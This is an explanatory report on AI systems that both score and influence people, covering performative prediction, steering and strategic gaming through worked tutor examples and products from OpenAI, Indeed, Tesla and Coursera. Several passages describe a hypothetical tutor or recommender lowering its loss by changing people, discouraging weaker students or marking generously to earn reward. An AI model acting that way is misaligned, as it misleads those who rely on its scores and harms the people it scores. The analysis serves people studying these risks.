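# Separating assessment from intervention when AI both scores people and influences them

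## What it means for one AI system to score people and influence them

Many AI systems judge people by grading essays, estimating the chance that a borrower will default, or ranking job applicants. Many also influence people by teaching them, advising them or choosing what they see. Often one system, or one company's connected products, does both to the same person. There are good reasons to combine the two. A tutor, for example, can't teach a student well without any idea of what she has understood. But once a system has changed the people it judges, their outcomes alone don't prove that it judged them correctly.

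In this report, a score is any judgement a system makes about a person, such as a grade, a class like "high risk", a probability or a ranking. An intervention is anything a system does that can change the person scored, including giving advice or providing help such as a place on a course or a cheaper loan. The scorer is the component or body that produces the score, and the adviser is the one that teaches, persuades, makes recommendations to or otherwise influences the person. They may be two companies, two programs, or a single model that switches between the jobs in one conversation. The definitions overlap a little, because a score becomes an intervention as soon as the person sees it and reacts.

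An AI tutor might teach a student school statistics for a year. It explains the material, sets exercises, gives hints and decides which topic comes next. It also keeps a running forecast of her final grade. In June it marks her final assessment, and the grade goes to the universities she has applied to. The same system therefore forecasts an outcome, influences it for a year and then measures it.

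### Three ways the combination goes wrong

A score can change the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that predicts an applicant will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the default. Researchers call this causal effect of a prediction on its outcome performativity. The effect can also make a prediction false, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and prevents the readmission by arranging extra care. The tutor might decide in October that the student is weak and give her only easy exercises. She would then never see the harder topics, and her poor results in June would make the forecast look accurate.

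A person can adapt to the score. Warwick Business School gives the example of a hospital that measures how many patients a doctor sees. The doctor will try to raise the number, and can do so either by organising appointments better or by rushing them. Gaming means changing the measured result without changing the quality it stands for. The combined tutor makes gaming easier than an outside examiner would, because the student gets a year of practice answers back from the same marker she has to satisfy. If she notices that it gives credit for listing assumptions, she can paste the same list into every answer.

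An AI system that both scores people and influences them can make its predictions more accurate by changing the people it scores. For example, if a music service's owners judge it by how well it guesses a listener's next song, it can improve its guesses by playing the same few artists until the listener wants nothing else. Lowering prediction error by changing people, instead of by predicting them better, is steering. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, an essay on AI that infers mental states, describes a more harmful case. A system predicts that someone will withdraw socially, recommends fewer unfamiliar activities, and then appears accurate when the person becomes isolated. If the system had instead helped the person reconnect with others, a conventional evaluation might have counted its prediction as a mistake.

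Steering happens, whether or not anyone intends it, when something in the system's development, such as its training or its owners' choice of which version to keep, favours changes in people that make the scores accurate. The bank's case lacks this element, because the bank doesn't profit from the default it helps to cause.

### Loss, reward and shifting data

Developers train a predictive model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. Suppose the tutor predicts the probability that the student will pass, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the result, with a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0. If her true chance of passing is 0.5, the best forecast is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.25. Teaching that raises her chance to 0.9 allows the average loss to fall to 0.09, and so does teaching that lowers her chance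 to 0.1. The loss doesn't measure whether she learned any statistics, so it doesn't rule out training the tutor to teach badly. Whether a real training process would do that is an empirical question.

A reward is a number that developers attach to what a system does. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training makes it take the actions that earned more reward more often. If developers reward the tutor for its students' grades, and the tutor awards those grades, it can earn reward more quickly by marking generously than by teaching well.

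Models also learn from past cases and work best when new cases resemble them. Distribution shift is a change in the data that breaks this resemblance. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the model itself causes. The hospital's readmission forecast causes the second kind when it leads to extra care that works, because patients who would have returned no longer do. A hospital that retrains its model on the new records may conclude that these patients were at little risk and withdraw the care that was keeping them well.

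Two older observations describe much of the same problem. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily social decisions rely on a number, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it tracks.

### Systems that did both in 2025 and 2026

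The tutor is only slightly ahead of real products. In December OpenAI (2025) launched a course called AI Foundations inside its chatbot, ChatGPT, which it described as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop". Learners who complete the course earn a certification of job-ready AI skills, and OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. It enlisted the course platform Coursera and the testing organisation ETS to help maintain standards, but did not specify in the announcement what marks the assessment. According to the help pages for OpenAI's certification app, some role-play assessments can return a score along with a feedback summary written by an AI. Coursera receives results and progress but no chat history. This protects the learner's privacy but doesn't by itself separate teaching from marking, because ChatGPT may still use its memories of the learner to personalise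 what happens within ChatGPT.

OpenAI also runs free Academy courses with a much cruder scorer. To earn a badge, which OpenAI says is not a certification, a learner must get 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions drawn from a bank of 50. Scoring of this kind can't become more lenient because the same system taught the learner, but learners can still game the test. Anyone who fails may try again with a new random selection, and three attempts at 20 questions each would reveal about 39 of the 50 on average.

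Coursera has let an AI pass or fail written assignments that other learners used to mark. Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* describes a trial in which the AI graded about 300,000 submissions against the instructors' rubrics. Learners also received feedback from Coach, an AI assistant that Coursera presents as teaching people how to learn. On the first attempt, 72% passed, compared with 88% when humans did the marking, and learners made more attempts on average. The lower pass rate suggests that the AI marked more strictly. The extra attempts are harder to interpret, because a learner who revises on Coach's feedback until they pass may have learned the material or just what the grader accepts. Coursera does not use AI grading in content that counts towards a for-credit degree.

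In hiring, one company can help a candidate write an application and then score it for an employer. The job site Indeed launched two AI agents in September 2025, Career Scout for job seekers and Talent Scout for employers. Through Career Scout, Indeed coaches candidates, helps write their résumés and runs mock interviews. For employers, it scores applications and sorts them by what it calls a Smart Fit Score. Indeed doesn't say on its product pages whether it uses anything from the coaching in the scores, but both Career Scout and the matching tool that suggests candidates to employers use a person's profile and activity on the site.

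Indeed's answer to worries about automated judgement, as one of its executives told OpenAI, is that employers remain the final decision-makers. But *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), which examines a recruiting tool under the European Union's AI law, argues that a provider that supplies the information behind a decision can't fully escape responsibility for the result. That seems right, because a recruiter given a sorted list may never read to the end of it, even with time to do so.

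Car insurance is the easiest case to inspect because Tesla publishes its formula. The formula in Tesla's *Safety Score* forecasts collisions per million miles from hard braking, speeding, late-night driving and four other behaviours, then converts the forecast to a score between 0 and 100. Tesla also gives tips for raising the score, which it uses to help set the driver's monthly premium. One unit of hard braking lowers an otherwise perfect score to about 95, so drivers know what to work on. Most of the advice, such as keeping a safe distance, would make any driver safer, but a driver can also keep a score of 100 by running an amber light to avoid braking hard.

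Tesla gives a flat score of 100 to miles driven on FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system it sells. A driver who scores 80 when driving manually and uses FSD for half their miles gets a combined score of 90, and in some states a lower premium, without driving any better. The FSD miles may well be safer, but Tesla assigns the 100 instead of estimating it with the formula, and the company gains when drivers respond by using FSD more. Tesla already runs the same score without tying it to premiums in California, where policyholders can opt in to see it for educational purposes only.

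Other insurers combine the roles in similar ways, and some say openly that they want to change how people drive. Admiral's *Collaborating across the industry to help young drivers build safer driving habits* (2026) describes feedback and rewards as ways to form good habits. Zego's *Telematics car insurance* offers a driver rating, tips, up to £60 a year in gift cards and a renewal price that depends on the rating. Suncorp's *AAMI App reveals users are driving more safely* reports that 52% of drivers who started with a score below 85 later raised it, and attributes this to safer behaviour. But people who start with an unusually bad score tend to do better next time by chance alone, and the app encourages drivers to raise the score itself, so crash records would be better evidence of whether their driving improved.

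Chatbots now estimate distress and respond to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that December. OpenAI trains the model to calm such conversations and point users to professional help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stronger intervention for adults who sign up. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert a contact the user chose in advance. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert.

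Almost everyone would want a system that detects this kind of danger to respond, but it is hard to check afterwards whether the response helped. If OpenAI judged the model by how often users went on to mention suicide, a model that taught users to keep quiet would appear to succeed. OpenAI instead reports a fall of 65% to 80% in unsatisfactory replies. This figure avoids the problem because it measures how well replies comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, but it doesn't show how the users fared.

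Assessment and intervention are barely separate in recommenders, the systems that choose which posts, videos or songs people see. A recommender scores how likely a person is to respond to each item, uses the scores to choose what to show, and feeds the person's response into the next round of scoring. The social network X published code for its feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, the system uses a neural-network design from the language model Grok-1 and mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform.

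### Whether anyone has proposed a general rule

No one seems to have proposed a general rule for AI that whatever scores a person should be separate from whatever influences them. The relevant work is scattered, though, and such a proposal may exist under another name. Some researchers argue that the influence deserves its own evaluation. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats AI tutors, coaches and companions as "behavioral interventions deployed at scale" and asks how using them affects people, which ordinary tests of correct answers don't measure.

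*Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* comes closest to the rule. It recommends that, where ethics allow, researchers compare predictions that nobody sees, predictions that people see but nobody acts on, and predictions that lead to an intervention. It also argues that a clinician who has already received the model's classification can't provide an independent check on it. These are sound rules for a study, but an organisation could follow all of them and still use one system both to score people and to influence them.

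Other proposals use similar words for different arrangements. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of health advice from large language models, separates an Advisor from an Auditor, but the Auditor judges the quality of the advice, whereas a scorer judges the person receiving it. *The Scientist AI*, from the AI-safety organisation LawZero, describes a predictor that, like gravity, has no preference about what happens, and so would have no reason to steer anyone. However, the proposal is about making powerful AI safe in general and doesn't specify, for example, who should mark a school's exams.

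Anyone deciding about a real tutor must therefore draw on several literatures. Work on performative prediction covers forecasts that change outcomes, and Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 examples of it. Work on strategic classification covers people who adjust to a scoring rule. Machine learning and computer security offer ways to build a separation into software. The longest practical experience comes from professions that faced the conflict well before AI. In auditing, for example, independence rules restrict the advice a firm may sell to a company whose accounts it checks.

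## Establishing whether a score changes the outcome it predicts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publicly forecast an economy correctly, because people would act on the forecast and change the outcome. The same argument applies to the tutor. If it announces in October that 60% of a class will pass in June, some students will relax and others will give up or work harder, so there seems to be no reason why exactly 60% should pass.

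### Why a published forecast can still come true

Three scholars answered Morgenstern in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can stay correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

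The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing. The horizontal axis of a square shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome it causes, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

Suppose the tutor announces the same pass probability, θ, to all its students, and the share who then pass is 0.3 + 0.5θ. A higher forecast therefore leads more students to pass. If the tutor announces 0.2, 40% pass, and if it announces 0.9, 75% pass, so both forecasts are wrong. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, the solution to θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ.

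Finding that number is harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people believe the forecast. If the students trusted the tutor less, so that 0.3 + 0.25θ of them passed, the correct announcement would be 0.4, and if the tutor still announced 0.6, only 45% would pass. The existence result also has limits. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

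A forecast can also come true when the forecaster knew nothing. Palacio-Vera models people who do whatever they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If they believe a forecast that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, though it might have survived without the forecast. So an accurate public score is weaker evidence that the scorer knew something than an equally accurate score that nobody saw.

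### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and founded the field of the same name. Developers normally assume that their data come from a fixed source, whichever model they choose. The paper replaces that source with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that appears once the model is in use. The tutor has a single parameter, the probability it announces, and D(θ) is a class in which a share 0.3 + 0.5θ passes.

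Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D. The performative risk, PR(θ), is Risk(θ, D(θ)), the model's average loss on the people it has influenced. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Stability matters because developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. If a tutor first announces a 0.2 probability of passing, 40% of students pass, so the retrained tutor announces 0.4 the next year. Pass rates in the following three years are 50%, 55% and 57.5%. The forecast approaches 0.6, and the remaining gap halves each year. Retraining at 0.6 returns the same forecast, so 0.6 is stable.

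Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. They define the sensitivity of the map, ε, as the most that the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. They measure movement with the earth mover's distance, which for pass-or-fail results is the difference between two pass rates, so the tutor's ε is 0.5. For the loss, γ measures how sharply it curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining gap by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1 and the tutor's gap halves each round, as it did above. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to settle.

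The loss is lowest at a forecast of 1.0, not at the stable forecast of 0.6. If a share q of students passes, the average squared error is q(1 − θ)² + (1 − q)θ². Substituting 0.3 + 0.5θ for q cancels the squared terms and leaves PR(θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ, so the loss falls as the forecast rises. It is 0.24 at the stable forecast and 0.20 at the optimal one, where the tutor tells every student that they are certain to pass and 80% of them do.

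Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models can't be far apart when sensitivity is low. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. For the tutor, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. Both are large for a forecast that can only run from 0 to 1, so the bound gives little reassurance here.

### Learning and steering

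The tutor that announces 1.0 has a lower loss than the tutor that announces 0.6, but it doesn't know more about its students. To separate knowledge from influence, let φ be the model that was in use before, and add and subtract the new model's loss on the old model's data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who give this split, call the two ways of lowering the total "learning" and "steering". The learning term, before the bracket, is the new model's loss on people before they respond to it. The steering term, inside the bracket, is the change in that loss after they respond.

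The table shows the split for the class above and for a weaker one, in which the share who pass is 0.1 + 0.5θ. The tutor has been announcing the stable forecast in each class, so φ is 0.6 in the stronger class and 0.2 in the weaker one.

| Class | Forecast announced | Share who pass | Learning term | Steering term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6 (stable) | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
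| Stronger | 1.0 (optimal) | 80% | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weaker | 0.2 (stable) | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Weaker | 0 (optimal) | 10% | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

In the stronger class, where 60% of students pass, announcing 1.0 describes the students poorly and raises the learning term from 0.24 to 0.40. The students' response then lowers the loss by 0.20, which more than offsets this increase. In the weaker class, the tutor gets its lowest loss by telling everyone that they will fail, and half of the students who would have passed then fail.

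Only the steering term is objectionable in a scorer. Developers can lower the learning term only by making the score fit people better as they already are, which is what anyone who relies on a grade wants. A negative steering term means people have become easier to score, which can result from bad teaching as well as good. With responses like these, a tutor that steers gains by pushing students up when its stable forecast is above 0.5 and down when it is below. It would therefore discourage the students who most need help.

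In the stronger class, 20% more of the students pass. I think that justifies the tutor's approach if the tutor is an adviser, whose job is to help students pass, but not if the tutor is a scorer. A university that reads "certain to pass" on an application has received a false statement, and the rule that produced it would have halved the pass rate in the class next door.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model also has information about each person. To adapt it to the tutor, suppose that half the students do their homework, and that if every student were given a forecast of 0.5, 70% of this half and 30% of the others would pass. Suppose too that a forecast above or below 0.5 raises or lowers a student's real chance of passing by a tenth of the difference. The stable forecasts are about 0.72 and 0.28. The optimal ones are 0.75 and 0.25, and they produce pass rates of 72.5%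 and 27.5%. The average pass rate stays at 50%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss that the tutor had gained accuracy by pushing the two groups apart.

The gain from steering depends heavily on how strongly people respond to the forecast. If the stronger class passed at a rate of 0.48 + 0.2θ, the stable forecast would still be 0.6, but the optimal forecast would be only 0.63 and would reduce the loss by less than 0.001. This is why it matters how much a system could change people on average, which is called its performative power.

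A nonzero steering term doesn't prove that anyone steered. When the honest tutor retrains from 0.2 to 0.4, its steering term is +0.02, because the students respond to the new forecast and make it slightly less accurate. An evaluator should worry about a process that selects models because the term is negative. The split also depends on the choice of φ, so the baseline has to come from before the change being assessed. If an auditor arrives after the tutor has switched to 1.0 and uses that year's results as the baseline, the steering term is zero because the influence is already in the data.

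### Why good calibration doesn't settle the question

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the people given a 70% chance of passing, 70% pass. Checking calibration would expose the tutor in the table, which announced 100% when only 80% passed, but it would not expose every case of steering.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can choose at random among several forecasts can always reach calibration efficiently, even when outcomes jump in response to the forecast. Perdomo also constructed a case in which a calibrated forecaster has the worst possible loss. In this case, the true probability of the outcome is the forecast plus 0.01 when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and the forecast minus 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a value slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated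 but has a loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a forecaster who always announces 0 or always announces 1.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer the outcomes it predicts. That follows if accuracy is the only aim, but the example is also a good reason not to make accuracy a scorer's only aim. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 have the same loss, yet with the tutor, one would fail 99% of the students and the other would pass 99%. Either forecast is also off by just one percentage point, which few calibration checks would detect, so steering is hardest to see when people follow the forecast most closely. Perdomo accepts that part of the remedy is to rethink the goals of prediction and choose a loss that reflects them.

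There can also be several stable forecasts. Suppose students who hear 0.1 mostly give up, students who hear 0.9 mostly keep working, and both forecasts come true. Both are perfectly calibrated with a loss of 0.09, and retraining would change neither. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A developer can check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to the data the current one already produces and seeing whether the new one does better. But those data don't show how students would have done under the other forecast.

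### Self-fulfilling and self-negating scores

In all the examples so far, the outcome moves towards the forecast, so the scores are self-fulfilling to some degree. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team therefore replaces life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. A score is self-negating if it helps prevent what it predicts, as the readmission forecast does.

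A school that gives extra lessons when forecasts are low might have a pass rate of 0.9 − 0.5θ. The stable forecast is again 0.6, with a loss of 0.24, but retraining from 0.8 now gives forecasts of 0.5, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.6125, which are alternately too low and too high. The tutor gains little by steering students. Its best choice is to announce 0.575, which lowers the loss by only about 0.001, because the pass rate moves in the opposite direction to the forecast. A self-negating score is therefore less open to abuse, but it looks mistaken when the extra help succeeds.

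Cut-offs make self-negating scores much harder to handle. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, everyone passes if the forecast chance of passing is below 0.5 and fails if it is 0.5 or more. That could happen if a school gave intensive help only to students below the cut-off and nobody could pass without it. No single forecast comes true, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply because the pass rate jumps at the cut-off.

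Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin, which assign help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. They say the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. Doctors who treat every patient above a given risk create the same kind of jump.

### Changes in outcomes and changes in inputs

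A score may change the outcome, the information that goes into the score, or both. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only the outcome changes. A school district predicts graduation from students' past marks and living situation. Extra help can't alter a student's past marks, but it can raise her chance of graduating. Researchers call this outcome performativity.

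The same survey gives an example of a change in the inputs, which machine-learning researchers call features. A family learns that a model that predicts students' success counts the books in the home, so they buy some. If nobody reads them, the student's score rises but her prospects don't change. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers this kind of gaming as a special case, since D(θ) describes features and outcomes together.

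An evaluator needs to know whether only the mix of features has changed, which Fybish and Susnjak call covariate shift, or whether the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed, which they call concept shift. A triage system that alters when patients come to hospital may cause only covariate shift, and a model of what their symptoms mean can remain correct. Care that prevents readmissions causes concept shift by changing patients' outcomes. Filling shelves with unread books also causes concept shift, because a full bookshelf no longer predicts what it did, even though no student's prospects have changed. A weakened relationship is therefore not enough to show that a score has changed people's outcomes.

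### Where the theory stood in 2026

For several years most proofs assumed that people respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice", mainly because of cut-offs. Strong responses can make a stable model hard to find even when they don't jump. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that around the point where retraining is no longer certain to converge, finding a stable model becomes as hard in general as finding an equilibrium in a game with many possible strategies, for which nobody expects a fast method. This difficulty concerns models with many parameters. For the tutor's single number, trying values and narrowing the range would still work as long as the response was continuous.

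Farina and Perdomo avoided both problems by letting the system choose at random among several models. They proved that a mixture of the models produced by many standard learning methods is stable on average, however people respond. In the extreme cut-off case, if a tutor announced either 0.5 or slightly less with equal probability, half its classes would pass, and no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on those results. This ends the cycle of retraining but doesn't make the score useful, because every class still passes or fails as a whole and the forecast is about 0.5 each time.

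Their later method needs far fewer deployments, in which developers put a new model into use and watch the response. The number of deployments grows with the number of parameters but only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, so each tenfold gain in accuracy adds a fixed number. This saving matters more to a school than computing time, since each deployment may take a year. But the guarantee requires a convex loss, one with a single valley as the parameters vary, and Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity even a stable mixture may not exist. The losses of neural networks generally aren't convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work that eases this problem by measuring sensitivity through changes in the predictions instead of the parameters, but a tutor built on a large language model is still far from the cases the theorems cover best.

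There are few methods for finding optimal models, as Farina and Perdomo note, and all the known ones make strong assumptions about how people respond. A scorer has little reason to want an optimal model anyway, given what the optimal tutor does to the weaker class. The lack of methods also doesn't make steering unlikely, because a developer who keeps the version of a tutor with the lowest loss in use is already selecting for low performative risk.

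Strong responses also make errors larger. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies systems that give a range which should contain the true outcome a stated share of the time, such as 90%. It includes simulations with a response of the same form as the tutor's, a + Lθ. The ranges miss more often than they should, by an amount that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L) and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Raising L from 0.5 to 0.9 makes that error five times as large, so a developer would need about 25 times as many cases to offset the increase. The same factor affects the tutor's stable forecast, which equals a/(1 − L). A mistake of 0.01 in a moves the forecast by 0.02 when L is 0.5 and by 0.1 when L is 0.9.

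### What the framework leaves out

In the basic distribution map, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before and however long people have had to react. Students' results do depend on history and time. Suppose a tutor's forecast of 0.6 would eventually produce a 60% pass rate, but the rate starts at 40% and moves only halfway towards that level each year. If the tutor announces 0.6 from the beginning, 50% of students pass in the first year and 55% in the second. An evaluator who stopped after a year would call the tutor overconfident, even though its forecast is right in the long run.

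Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which each new set of data depends on both the model and the previous set. Under these extensions, a model counts as stable only if people have also stopped adapting to it. This describes a school better, but it can take years to test, and the survey reports no known solution when developers must rely on real responses that arrive slowly.

The theory also assumes that the sensitivity ε, or at least an upper limit on it, is known, but usually nobody has measured it. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but simulated the borrowers' responses with a formula. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments, and explain that collecting one could be very expensive or even unethical. The convergence condition is therefore useful for reasoning about what could happen, but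 a developer can't look up ε for a new tutor and declare the tutor safe.

The framework also omits the option of having no score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) observes that Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models only with one another, so they do not define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. The tutor example has the same gap. The 0.3 in 0.3 + 0.5θ is the pass rate when the tutor tells everyone that they will fail, which may be well below the rate when it tells them nothing.

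To find out whether a score changes the outcome, someone therefore has to vary the score for reasons unrelated to the people scored. A school could announce a forecast of 0.5 to one randomly chosen group of students and 0.7 to another. If 55% of the first group and 65% of the second passed, dividing the difference in pass rates by the difference in forecasts would give the slope of 0.5. To measure the effect of having a score at all, the school could add a holdout, a random group for whom the tutor computes a forecast but neither shows it nor acts on it. With about 400 students in each of the two groups that hear a forecast, the school would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so one class isn't enough. The school would also have to keep the groups apart, because students may tell each other their forecasts and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, extra help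 for one student can mean less for another.

Such a trial is also an intervention. If the response is that strong, telling 100 students 0.5 instead of 0.7 will cause ten more of them to fail. A school could reduce the harm by narrowing the gap between the forecasts, but halving the gap would require about four times as many students.

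## Working out how people respond to being scored

The distribution map describes how a whole population changes when a developer deploys a new model. Strategic classification starts instead with a single person who wants a good score and will give something up to get it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a scorer, called Jury, and the people it scores, called Contestant.

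The scorer first publishes a rule, f, which turns a person's features, such as her exam mark, into a pass or a fail. The person then picks the features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where x is her original features and c is the cost of changing them. If she already passes, she changes nothing. Otherwise, she makes the lowest-cost change that gets her a pass, unless that cost is greater than the value of the pass.

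The scorer wants to judge people on the features they started with. Because it chooses its rule before people respond, it can work out how they would respond to each possible rule and publish the one that will be most accurate after they have responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule performatively optimal.

### Why the pass mark rises

Suppose a pass is worth 1 to every student, the pass mark is 70, and each extra mark gained by gaming takes 0.04 worth of effort, perhaps evenings spent memorising phrases that score well. Gaining 25 marks this way takes effort worth exactly 1, so every student within 25 marks of the threshold games and passes, and a student who deserves 45 gets the same result as one who deserves 70.

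The scorer can respond by raising the threshold to 95. Students who deserve less than 70 now need more than 25 extra marks, so they give up. Everyone who deserves 70 or more can still pass, and the scorer makes no mistakes. But a student who deserves 80 must now gain 15 marks by gaming, at a cost of 0.6, to get a pass she has already earned.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average of this cost over everyone who deserves to pass. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a scorer always increases the burden when it improves its accuracy by raising its threshold above the level suited to honest people. They also point out that creditworthy Americans already open credit lines just to improve their scores.

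If an adviser that knows the rule halves the effort of gaming to 0.02 a mark, students can gain up to 50 marks. At a threshold of 95, everyone who deserves 45 or more then passes, as they did when the threshold was 70 and nobody had help. To shut out everyone who deserves less than 70 again, the scorer would need a threshold of 120, which is impossible on an exam marked out of 100. The table assumes that the marks students deserve are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

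| Threshold | Cost per mark | Lowest deserved mark that passes | Students who pass wrongly | Cost to a student who deserves 80 | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.04 | 45 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 82.5 | 0.04 | 57.5 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95 | 0.04 | 70 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 95 | 0.02 | 45 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Without the adviser, a threshold of 82.5 removes half the wrongful passes and imposes a quarter of the burden that a threshold of 95 does. Milli and colleagues recommend a point between the extremes for this kind of reason. The right point depends on how much harm a wrongful pass does.

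The adviser makes passing easier for deserving students too, but it can harm those who don't have it. If the scorer raises the threshold to 100 because some students have the adviser, a student without it who deserves 80 must spend 0.8 to pass. One who deserves 72 would have to spend 1.12, so she gives up and fails. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and showed that the gap in burden widens as the scorer protects itself against gaming.

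Finding the best threshold is easy with one mark but can be very hard with many features. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for separable costs, which roughly means that each state has a fixed cost however a person reached it, as marks do in the example. In an experiment on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming. But they proved that for general costs even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* adds that, under a similar assumption about which problems are hard, no fast method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve.

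### Gaming and improvement

So far, students have raised their marks only by faking, but real students also respond to exams by studying, and a good scoring rule should encourage that. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can do so, using the example of a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, which raises only the test mark, or copy the homework, which raises only the homework mark.

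Suppose a student's grade combines a test mark and a homework mark, and both rise in proportion to effort. An hour of study adds 2 points to both marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than study does, but matching an hour of study on both marks would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. Study is the best way to raise the grade if each mark counts for between a third and two-thirds of it, but cheating is best if only the test counts.

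A suitable weighting exists for this class when the two ratios of study's yield to the trick's yield add up to at least 1. Here both ratios are 2/3. If an adviser that knows how the marker works raises the yield of each trick to 5 points an hour, both ratios fall to 2/5. The student can then earn the same marks as an hour of study by spending 24 minutes on each trick, with 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that no rule can then get students to study if it never penalizes higher marks. If the adviser also taught well enough to raise the yield of study from 2 points an hour to 3, the ratios would add up to 1.2 and a suitable weighting would exist again.

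To choose such a rule, the teacher has to know which activities produce learning, and correlations in past data don't reveal that. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true outcome. Its example is a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond to the rule will improve if contributing makes people more skilled, but not if skilled people simply tend to contribute more. The company would see the same correlation in either case. Miller and colleagues proved that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover what causes what, so designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering causes.

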